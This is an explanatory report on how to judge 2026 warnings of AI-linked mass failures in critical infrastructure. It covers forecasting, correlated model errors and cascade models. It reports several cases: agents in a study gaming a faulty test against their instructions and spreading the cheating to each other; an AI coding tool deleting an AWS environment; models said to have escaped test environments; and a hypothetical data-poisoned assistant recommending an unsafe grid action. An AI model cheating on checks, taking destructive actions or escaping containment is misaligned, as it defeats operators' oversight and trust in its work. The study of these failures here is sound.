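# How to evaluate expert warnings of imminent mass failure from AI systems in critical infrastructure

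## What do the warnings claim, and how can the claims be checked?

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, banking, transport, communications and health care. A mass failure is the loss of one of these services across a large part of a country, or of several at once, for hours or longer. One bank's app going down for a morning would not count. The United States had a mass failure on 13 November 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, grounded flights nationwide for hours. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the trouble began when a contractor tried to install a router.

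In 2026, a research company, an investment firm, many technology companies and a group of mostly unnamed leaders in government and business all warned that failures on this scale, or attacks that might cause them, were close, and that AI was among the reasons. Judging these warnings requires a few terms from software security and forecasting.

### Faults, repairs and probabilities

Suppose a water company's engineers can run its pumps from home through a web page, and the page lets in anyone who types a certain malformed password. A software fault that an attacker can use, like this one, is called a vulnerability, and the code change that fixes it is called a patch. Security specialists call the vulnerability a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if a patch exists but the company has not yet installed it.

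An n-day can be nearly as bad as a zero-day because a patch can show attackers where the fault was, especially in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026), written for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, describes a race between attackers, who can now use AI to study a new patch, and the many users who still have to install it. The number of patches has also jumped. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

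A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. It depends heavily on the period and on what counts as an event. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures from Downdetector, a service that collects users' reports of outages. Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November 2026, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet the preceding 30 days had brought three major outages, compared with a typical five. Outages can therefore seem to be at crisis level when measured by weekly complaints but unusually low when measured by major outages per month.

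Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events then happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability of one in three is odds of 1 to 2.

### Three routes to an AI-linked failure

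A failure is AI-linked if AI ran the system, helped an attacker, or found faults that people then hastily repaired.

In an *operating error*, an AI system that controls equipment makes a mistake. The research company Gartner (2026) gives a hypothetical example from power networks, which use AI to balance generation against consumption from moment to moment. Without any attack, someone misconfigures the predictive model, and it misreads demand as instability. The control system then isolates parts of the grid or sheds load, which means disconnecting some customers on purpose to protect the rest. Gartner does not name a grid where this has happened.

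In an *AI-aided attack*, attackers use AI to find a vulnerability and write the program that exploits it. Attar and Habib think most attackers still keep a human in the loop. They expect that to change because freely available models are close to being able to carry out a whole attack alone.

In a *hurried repair*, defenders use AI to find so many bugs that engineers rush out emergency patches to core systems, and some of the patches break things. Three security veterans told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI finds bugs faster than anyone can fix them. Arun Sundararajan of New York University similarly said in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that detection has improved dramatically and correction has not kept up. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc,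 2026) reports that banks and the US National Security Agency attributed some of November's outages to rushed patches.

It matters which route a warning is about because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Gartner recommends an override that lets authorized operators take control back from an AI system. That would help with a misconfigured grid model but do little against someone wiping a bank's servers. Faster patching gives attackers less time but also leaves engineers less time to test.

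### Evidence that changes routes

Much of the public argument mixes different routes to failure. Attar and Habib open their case about attackers with the Microsoft outage of 12 November, though they say they are not sure malicious actors were involved. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) later traced the outage to a latent defect in Windows that surfaced when planned maintenance, rerouted traffic and peak load coincided, an explanation that involves no attacker.

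In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call the November disruptions a "mild preview" of what experts expect. They also write that most of these malfunctions appear to have come from efforts to secure systems, and that many future ones will be actual attacks. The column therefore treats disruptions apparently caused mostly by hurried repairs as a preview of AI-aided attacks.

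Lichtenberg (2026), *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, is the worst example of this confusion. The article also ran under a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI". Its main source is a television interview with Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, who said "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not seeing a cyberattack. He passed on a theory from an industry contact that programs which write code and fix themselves could overwhelm systems that cannot keep up. That is not an attack, and it does not fit neatly into any of the three routes. A day later, in the same magazine, Forlini (2026) attributed some of the outages to patches for flaws that AI had uncovered (*'A failure of implementation'*).

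News coverage can also mix reports of AI systems misbehaving into warnings about human attackers. In August 2026, over a hundred companies published an open letter about attackers. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) introduced the letter with the news that AI models had escaped their test environments and breached several organizations. Those incidents provide little evidence of what criminals can do with AI systems.

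Some of this borrowing is legitimate, though. The chance of a mass failure by attack is roughly a product of two factors:

P(mass failure by attack) = P(attackers get in) × P(the damage spreads widely, given that they got in)

An outage that began with a repair is evidence about the second factor but not the first. It shows how far a failure can spread once something has triggered it. VandeHei and Allen make a similar argument when they write that one vulnerability can stop a whole company or all air travel, whether a bad actor exploits it or someone triggers it in good faith. But such an outage is only a rough guide to how far an attack would spread. Attackers can pick the worst moment and also target the backups, whereas engineers who break something with an update usually know what they changed and can try to reverse it.

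An outage may also have nothing to do with AI. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the November outages were examples of a decades-old kind of failure. Each one supports a warning about AI only if there is evidence that AI contributed to it.

### Four warnings in six parts

A warning can be checked if its author has stated the event, its size, the place, the date by which it will happen, the cause, and the probability. If one of these is missing, the author or a critic can supply it afterwards to fit what happened.

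OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, dates from 27 August 2026 and had more than 100 signatories then, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The count later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The table lists the letter alongside the other three warnings.

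| | Gartner | Attar and Habib | VandeHei and Allen | OpenAI (open letter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Shutdown of national critical infrastructure | A cyberattack | Cyberattacks on business and critical infrastructure | More widespread and sophisticated attacks |
| Size | "Shut down", no threshold | "Economically destabilizing", no threshold | "Highly disruptive", no threshold | None |
| Place | Any G20 country | None | None | None |
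| Date | By 2028 | Within a year of 13 November 2026 | Within 18 months of 22 November 2026 | "In the coming months" |
| Cause | Misconfigured AI | Attackers, by implication with AI | Attackers, increasingly with AI | Attackers with AI |
| Probability | None ("will") | One in three | None ("will") | None ("will") |

Gartner predicted on 12 February 2026 that misconfigured AI "will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" by 2028. This looks like the most precise of the four warnings, but Gartner attaches no probability to it. If "will" means certainty, the prediction is refuted if no such shutdown happens in time, but Gartner's analysts seem unlikely to mean certainty. "Shut down" could mean losing one power station for an hour or a national grid for a day. The cause is also unclear. Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst behind the announcement, says the next great failure may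 come from "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", and all three can bring down a system with no AI in it.

Gartner's prediction could easily come true even if the risk in any one country stayed low, because it covers the whole G20 and runs until 2028. The G20 is a group of large economies with 19 member countries, plus the European Union and the African Union. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 19 countries has a 2 per cent chance per year of a qualifying shutdown, independently of the others. The chance of at least one shutdown is then about 51 per cent if "by 2028" means before the year begins, and about 67 per cent if it means by the end of that year. Someone who fixed the meaning of "shut down" and "by 2028" could later mark the prediction right or wrong, but that one result would provide almost no evidence about Gartner's calibration.

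Of the four warnings, only Bridgewater's includes a number. Attar and Habib write that the firm is "managing money based on a one-in-three chance" that some attack will destabilize the economy by mid-November 2027. They set no threshold for "economically destabilizing" in that sentence and leave discussion of potential impacts to a later piece, so the term could mean a week of falling share prices or a recession. The phrase "managing money based on" also leaves some doubt about whether one in three is the firm's best estimate or a cautious planning figure, since an investor who fears large losses may sensibly plan for a higher risk than they expect.

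With an agreed threshold, this warning could be scored in November 2027, but a year without an attack would be only weak evidence against it. Bridgewater put the chance of an attack at one in three, while a sceptic might say one in fifty. An attack would be strong evidence for Bridgewater, because Bridgewater's probability for it was about 17 times the sceptic's (0.333 divided by 0.02). If there is no attack, the evidence would favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1 (0.98 divided by 0.667). A reader who began at even odds between the two would still give Bridgewater about a 40 per cent chance of having had the better number. It would take four years without an attack, with the same two forecasts repeated each year, to move the odds to nearly 5 to 1 for the sceptic.

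The column by VandeHei and Allen is based on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, ranging from people who want faster AI development to people who want it shut down. All of them agreed that attacks would be "constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive over the next 18 months". People with different views could easily agree on this, since businesses already face cyberattacks every day and "constant" was arguably true when the column was published. VandeHei and Allen add that the chances of widespread disruption are "rising fast", which could mean a rise from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60. They also write that they mean "neither to forecast nor frighten", which is odd given the statement about the next 18 months. The only probability they give for a destabilizing attack comes from Bridgewater, so a reader who sees both the column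 and Bridgewater's warning should count that figure only once.

Nobody could score the leaders' view as it stands. Nobody could score the open letter's warning either, because its signatories write that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" but do not say when it closes. Their only time phrase, "in the coming months", applies to attacks becoming more widespread and sophisticated. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) combined the two, reporting that the companies warned that organizations "only have months to prepare", a deadline the signatories had not set.

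The signatories wrote a call to action, and most of the text lists things for companies and governments to do. They make the outcome conditional on the response ("If we act decisively..."), so if 2027 passes without mass failure, that would not show they were wrong. Scoring them properly would take two forecasts, one for what happens if companies and governments follow the advice and one for what happens if they ignore it. The claim that attacks will spread could be tested more directly with an agreed count of incidents, though Attar and Habib caution that such attacks are hard to track systematically.

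### A vague warning, rewritten

The leaders' view makes a good candidate for repair, since it already has an end date. A version that someone could score might run as follows:

> Between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2028, a cyberattack will cut off electricity, running water, card payments or telephone service for at least ten million people in the United States for at least 24 hours, or will do at least $10 billion of damage there. By 22 November 2028, the operator or a federal agency will have publicly confirmed that an attack caused the outage or damage. The probability that both statements will prove true is *p* per cent.

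The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but there are some reference points. VandeHei and Allen count losing bank access or air travel for a day among the "small-scale scares" of the best case, so anything worse should last at least a day and affect a great many people. The $10 billion threshold is about the cost of the 2017 NotPetya worm, a program that spread by itself and destroyed data. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* gives that estimate and puts the cost of WannaCry, another 2017 worm, at about $1 billion. A second forecast with a $1 billion threshold would also be useful, because smaller events happen more often and would show sooner whether the leaders are well calibrated.

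The extra six months allow time to establish causes. The FAA's head gave Congress the fuller story of the router 18 days after the ground stop, even though it was an accident that nobody had tried to hide. The rewritten warning also excludes outages caused by repairs, so the disruptions that VandeHei and Allen offer as a preview would not count. AI's role belongs in a separate question, because investigators may be able to confirm an attack without learning which tools the attackers used. That question is how likely it is, if such an attack happens, that the attackers used AI to find or exploit the fault.

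Only the leaders can supply the remaining value, *p*. If "economically destabilizing" meant the same thing as these thresholds, Bridgewater's figure of one in three per year would come to about 46 per cent over 18 months at a steady rate. If asked separately and in private, the 50 leaders might give answers anywhere from 5 to 80 per cent, all of them compatible with the sentence they all agreed on.

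## How far does critical infrastructure depend on AI, and what has failed so far?

Gartner's prediction that misconfigured AI will shut down national infrastructure can come true only if some G20 country relies heavily enough on AI. Companies that run power grids, banks and transport networks use AI, but how heavily they rely on it depends on what comes between the AI system's output and the equipment.

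### Advice, limited action and full control

Infrastructure depends least on AI when the system gives *advice* and a person decides. Security staff at a telephone company might use a language model to sort alarms, and engineers in a grid control room might ask one which line to switch off for maintenance. Dependence is greater when the system *acts within fixed limits*. A bank might let its fraud model send customers alerts without approval but do nothing else, and a water company might let AI adjust its pumps as long as the pressure stays within a set range. Dependence is greatest when the system has *control with no person in the loop*, as in a driverless taxi that steers and brakes without anyone approving each move.

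These degrees blur in practice because automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, can give an advisory system nearly as much power as a controlling one. *SoK*, a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks normal but is unsafe. The engineer has full formal authority over the decision but is tired of alarms and short of time, and accepts the recommendation.

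Fixed limits stop an AI system from taking actions that are always forbidden, but not from taking a permitted action at the wrong time. For example, disconnecting a district may be right during a shortage but harmful an hour later.

It also matters whether people can still do the job without the AI. A control room that tries out an AI scheduler while its staff keep planning by hand barely depends on it. Five years later, if the planners have all left, the same scheduler may be indispensable.

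The percentage of utilities that use AI would be a poor measure of the danger, because it would count tools that summarize meetings alongside tools that open circuit breakers. Thapa and colleagues write that infrastructure organizations are adopting AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing. But they base this on published literature, make no claim about how common any use is, and warn that the public evidence is uneven across sectors. They also describe "shadow AI", which means staff using chatbots to troubleshoot or write code without approval or records. Even a careful survey of companies would miss some of this use, because managers can't report what they don't know about.

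### Dependence in both directions

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) is a study of the United States for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The researchers spent a year examining how AI and critical infrastructure affect each other, and drew on experience with earlier digital technologies in critical systems. They conclude that AI is "becoming essential" to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. That phrase describes growing dependence but doesn't establish how many grids would fail if their AI stopped tomorrow.

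They mainly compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time. They write that if an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The bank example somewhat understates the risk, since a fraud model that wrongly blocked every card payment would do far more harm than an unneeded alert. Their point about staff seems stronger. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a mistake.

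AI also depends on infrastructure, including data centres, which need power and water, and telecommunications, which carry its output. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts of power by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. AI could take up around 70 per cent of their capacity by then. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions in data centres could cause failures in other critical systems.

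A power grid and a data centre that runs its software could each need the other to recover from a blackout. Suppose a blackout outlasts the data centre's backup generators, and the grid company's restoration software runs there. Engineers couldn't easily restore power without the software, which can't run until the power returns. A company that can still restart the grid by hand can restore power, though slowly.

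### Cascades and human control in the research

Thapa and colleagues screened 250 sources, most of them published between January 2015 and January 2026, and kept 226. They sorted these by topic, and a source could count under several. Of the 226, 157 covered new capabilities for attack and defence, 65 covered ways into a system through its data, models or suppliers, 40 covered who really controls a system in a crisis, and 35 covered whether organizations can respond. Only 23, about a tenth of the total, covered failures that spread from one system to another.

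The reviewers attribute the shortage to the difficulty of observing such failures. The count alone doesn't establish whether cascades involving AI are rare or researchers have lacked the means to see them. The search also ended before the outages of November 2026, and the reviewers included safety failures only if they touched on security concerns such as misuse or loss of operational control, so the review may exclude an innocent misconfiguration of the kind Gartner describes.

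Thapa and colleagues end with six open problems, several of which concern cascades and human control:

- How long does it take to get from an AI system's first unsafe behaviour to containment, when some of the equipment is old and suppliers control parts of it? Researchers usually measure how accurately a detector spots trouble, which says little about whether anyone can act on the alarm in time.
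- Which limits would stop an error in one AI system from feeding into the next through shared data or automatic controls?
- How can people keep real authority over a system that acts faster than they can approve its actions?
- When many operators share one faulty model, who decides to withdraw it, and who tells the others?

### Why separate operators could fail together

Two water companies in different regions, with separate staff and pipes, seem unlikely to fail on the same day, but the chance rises if both rent the same AI model, keep their systems in the same cloud company's data centres, or take updates from the same supplier. One bad update or compromised model could then affect both at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning one caused by a shared component or fault. Pendleton and colleagues warned in January 2024 that a handful of cloud companies held much of the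 information and many of the systems that daily life relies on.

Operators could buy different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Several researchers have tested whether they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies.

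Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first: did it follow, contradict, or neither? All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

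Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Some of the 51 shared errors may be debatable, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed.

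Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Because 17 is a small count, Chen's range for the true rate is 3 to 8 per cent. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model, and a few such errors would noticeably change the count.

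How much would an operator gain by having a model from one family check a model from another? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models and a large number of true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity and tell whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9. The formula behind these figures shows why the gain is so small:

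P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong at once 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. In this example, an operator gains more from better models than from more varied ones.

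AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies across 568 questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these experiments involved a grid or a waterworks. A program that forecasts electricity demand from one company's own records may not share a language model's blind spots. A shared blind spot also causes simultaneous failures only if many operators face the same situation at once, as they might in a heatwave or after a misleading notice from a common supplier. Still, the results give operators who use language models for advice good reason not to treat a matching answer from a second model as independent confirmation.

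### Agents that copy one another's cheating

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests wrongly rejected correct code. The agents could report the fault or submit correct code anyway, but they could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Vaid ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents.

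Among agents running one of the models tested, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent cheated once they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejection was a weak deterrent. After an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid then put one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

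A company that runs infrastructure might test an agent alone, find it well behaved, and then connect it to dozens of others through a shared log. If one agent skipped a safety check and still got its job approved, the others could learn from the log to skip it too. This is an extrapolation, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Even on those, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and warnings from honest agents cut the cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 per cent after three rounds. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

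### Outages in which AI took part

The clearest dispute over an outage caused by AI concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act on its own, change one of the company's systems. According to the technology news site GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

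Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the incident had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report that a second incident had involved AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

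The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. In its reply, Amazon blames the permissions but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro may well have deleted it using permissions that a person should never have given it. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy on either account.

Amazon made a similar argument about some later outages on its shopping site. It said that in one of them an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but in the same statement it called the cause "unrelated to AI". By that standard, AI would almost never count as the cause of an outage, because a person nearly always granted the permission or took the advice.

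On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) cited a traffic officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more. The police blamed a "system failure", and investigators were still looking for its cause the next day. The OECD incident database entry *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) classes the stoppage as an AI incident because robotaxis are AI systems. That classification doesn't establish that the driving software failed, since a lost data connection or a crashed server might also stop a fleet.

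The largest of these cases, in Wuhan, was far from a mass failure. At least 100 taxis stopped and some passengers were stranded, but no one was injured. Among the cases that people with knowledge of the event say an AI system's own action triggered, the worst was much smaller, a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking tool in one AWS region.

Much larger outages have had other causes. Amazon blamed one of them, the AWS outage of October 2025, on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Forlini reported that hurried patches caused some of the outages of November 2026.

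This short list is only mild evidence that AI systems rarely cause outages. The Kiro incident became public because insiders talked to a newspaper, and companies may record similar failures as human error. A clean record from years when AI mostly gave advice would also be weak evidence of what will happen once it controls more equipment.

### What official guidance asks of operators

In 2025 several governments published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Thapa and colleagues cite the principles to support requiring a safe fallback for when the AI is wrong or compromised, and clarity about who has the authority to decide during an incident. But they find that existing frameworks, including these principles, give operators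 limited guidance on some of their hardest problems, which include old equipment, the need to run continuously, and models controlled by suppliers.

They recommend that operators limit each AI system's permissions, require a person's approval, and keep a way to undo what the system does when actions are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. They also recommend keeping an inventory of the AI components operators depend on and rehearsing work in a degraded mode. Under these rules, Kiro would have needed a person's approval before deleting an environment.

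## How does one fault become a mass failure, and why does it surprise experts?

When Kiro deleted its environment, AWS lost a cost-tracking tool in one region. The same mistake in a system that hundreds of others needed could have caused a mass failure. Damage spreads mainly when several systems share a fault, or when one system's failure brings down others that depend on it, called a cascade. Simple models of both help explain why people who know a system well can still badly misjudge how it will fail.

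### Backups that fail together

Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But if the generators share a fuel tank and water gets into it, neither will start. This is a common-mode failure. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of having a backup.

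The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put a number on the problem. It splits each unit's probability of failure, *p*, into a share *β* from causes that hit every unit at once and a remainder that hits each unit separately:

P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

If a tenth of the generators' failures come from shared causes, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times what the hospital would expect if the generators failed independently, and shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it.

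A third generator would barely help. With a tenth of failures shared, it would cut the risk only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the bad fuel stops all three. If failures were independent, it would cut the risk a hundredfold. Halving *β*, perhaps by giving each generator its own tank, would cut the risk to about 0.0006.

The hospital could also test each generator every month for years, measure *p* accurately, and learn nothing about *β*. To estimate *β*, engineers need records of units failing together, which are scarce because such failures are rare. The nuclear industry has worked on this since the 1970s. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk studies of US nuclear plants now mostly use a pair of more detailed models, which can distinguish the failure of two pumps out of four from the failure of all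 four. Shared AI models are too new to have a comparable record.

### Failures that cause more failures

A cascade can be modelled as a branching process, much like the spread of an infection. Let *R* be the average number of other systems that each failed system brings down directly. The first failure causes *R* more on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the average total is

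1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The table gives this total for three values of *R*, and then for the case where an engineer has underestimated *R* by just 0.009.

| Estimated *R* | Average total failures | Average total if *R* is really 0.009 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 |

The same small mistake hardly matters when *R* is 0.5 but multiplies the damage by ten when *R* is 0.99. Once *R* reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite answer. Above 1, a cascade may still die out early by chance, but it may also continue until there are no systems left to fail.

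An incomplete list of dependencies leads to this kind of mistake. Suppose a planner knows of 18 other systems that depend on each system, and each of those has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the system it depends on fails. Then *R* is 0.9 and the average cascade involves 10 failures. If the planner has missed one dependent system, *R* is 0.95 and the average is 20. If the planner has missed two, *R* is 1, and the estimate of 10 is completely wrong even though the planner correctly listed nine-tenths of the dependencies.

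Experience can mislead too, because cascades with the same *R* vary widely in size. If each failed system has many dependents, each with a small chance of failing, about 37 per cent of cascades stop at the first failure even at *R* = 0.99, and about three-quarters involve ten failures or fewer. An operator who has seen many small outages could wrongly conclude that outages always stay small.

The model leaves out a lot. It keeps *R* constant, but in a power grid each line that fails shifts its load onto the others, making them more likely to fail. It also assumes that damage only branches outward and never returns to the system where it started.

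### Two networks that need each other

Damage returns to where it started when systems depend on each other in a loop, as a power grid and the data centre that runs its software do. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes an example in which one power station fails, the damage passes back and forth through such a loop, and more than half the system blacks out.

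Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published the best-known model of this in the journal *Nature* in 2010, having first posted it as *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). In its simplest form, every power station depends on one server and that server depends on the same station. A station or server works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving part of its own network. The cascade then runs in rounds:

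1. Some accident knocks out a random share of the power stations.
2. Their partner servers fail, and the server network breaks into pieces.
3. Servers outside the largest piece fail as well, and their partner power stations go down with them.
4. The power network breaks up further, more servers fail, and the rounds continue until nothing else changes.

For large networks with randomly placed links, the final outcome follows from one equation:

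*P* = *s*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

Here *s* is the share of stations that survive the first accident, *P* is the share still working at the end, and *k* is the average number of links per station or server. The bracket is the probability that a station or server is connected to the surviving part of its network. It is squared because a station and its partner must both be connected.

With four links on average, an accident that knocks out 38 per cent of the stations leaves about 37 per cent working at the end, but one that knocks out 39 per cent leaves essentially none. A single network with no partner would keep about 54 per cent of its stations working after losing 39 per cent, and would shrink gradually to nothing as the initial loss approached 75 per cent. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, describes the same contrast between gradual breakdown in single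 networks and abrupt collapse in coupled ones.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a design that protects a single network can weaken a pair of networks that depend on each other. A network with a few very well-connected hubs usually survives random failures, because most failures miss the hubs. But when two such networks are interdependent, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected partner in the other and fail when that partner fails. Studies have also found that networks laid out in physical space are vulnerable even to very small local failures, according to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (2023).

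Critics object that real networks have buffers and repair crews. A data centre whose power fails switches to batteries and then to diesel, and when a power station loses its control link, staff may run it by hand for hours while technicians restore the link. The model does not include time, so nothing can be repaired between rounds. Some of its developers, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin, accepted part of this point in 2010 when they showed that if enough stations and servers can work without a partner, the collapse is gradual rather than abrupt.

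A second objection, from electrical engineers, is that part of a grid can have power without being connected to the largest surviving piece. A town with its own power station, for example, can keep its lights on when it is cut off. In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with more detailed models of a power grid and its communications. In all but the most extreme of the detailed models, more connection between the grid and its communications made the grid safer, because operators could use the communications to control the damage.

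Direct-current links acted as a buffer during the North American blackout of 2003. Québec kept nearly all its power because only these links joined it to its neighbours, and disturbances do not pass easily through them. However, such links cannot deliver instant help when a neighbour suddenly loses a power station. Buldyrev's model is good evidence that coupled systems *can* collapse without much warning, but because real grids can have buffers, its thresholds are not a sound basis for predicting when one will.

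### Whether accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however careful their operators are. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way that the operators could not understand at the time. A system is *complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. It is *tightly coupled* if one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. In a system that is both, Perrow argued, small faults will eventually combine into a large accident. He called such accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are very rare.

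He was also sceptical of the obvious remedies. Extra safety devices add parts, which can interact in more ways. Giving one person control creates a dilemma, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central orders.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. They called these high-reliability organisations because they ran dangerous and complicated operations with remarkably few accidents. On a carrier, sailors follow rank in quiet times, but under pressure they defer to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This shift in authority is a fairly direct reply to Perrow's dilemma. The researchers also credited constant training, spare staff and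 equipment, and rewards for people who report their own mistakes.

Evidence rarely settles this argument. A clean record is compatible with Perrow's theory because an accident may still happen. After an accident, believers in high reliability can say the organisation had stopped being reliable. Scott Sagan attempted a fairer test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, where discipline was strict and no accidental war had occurred. He found many more close calls than he had expected, including some caused by safety devices, and mostly sided with Perrow.

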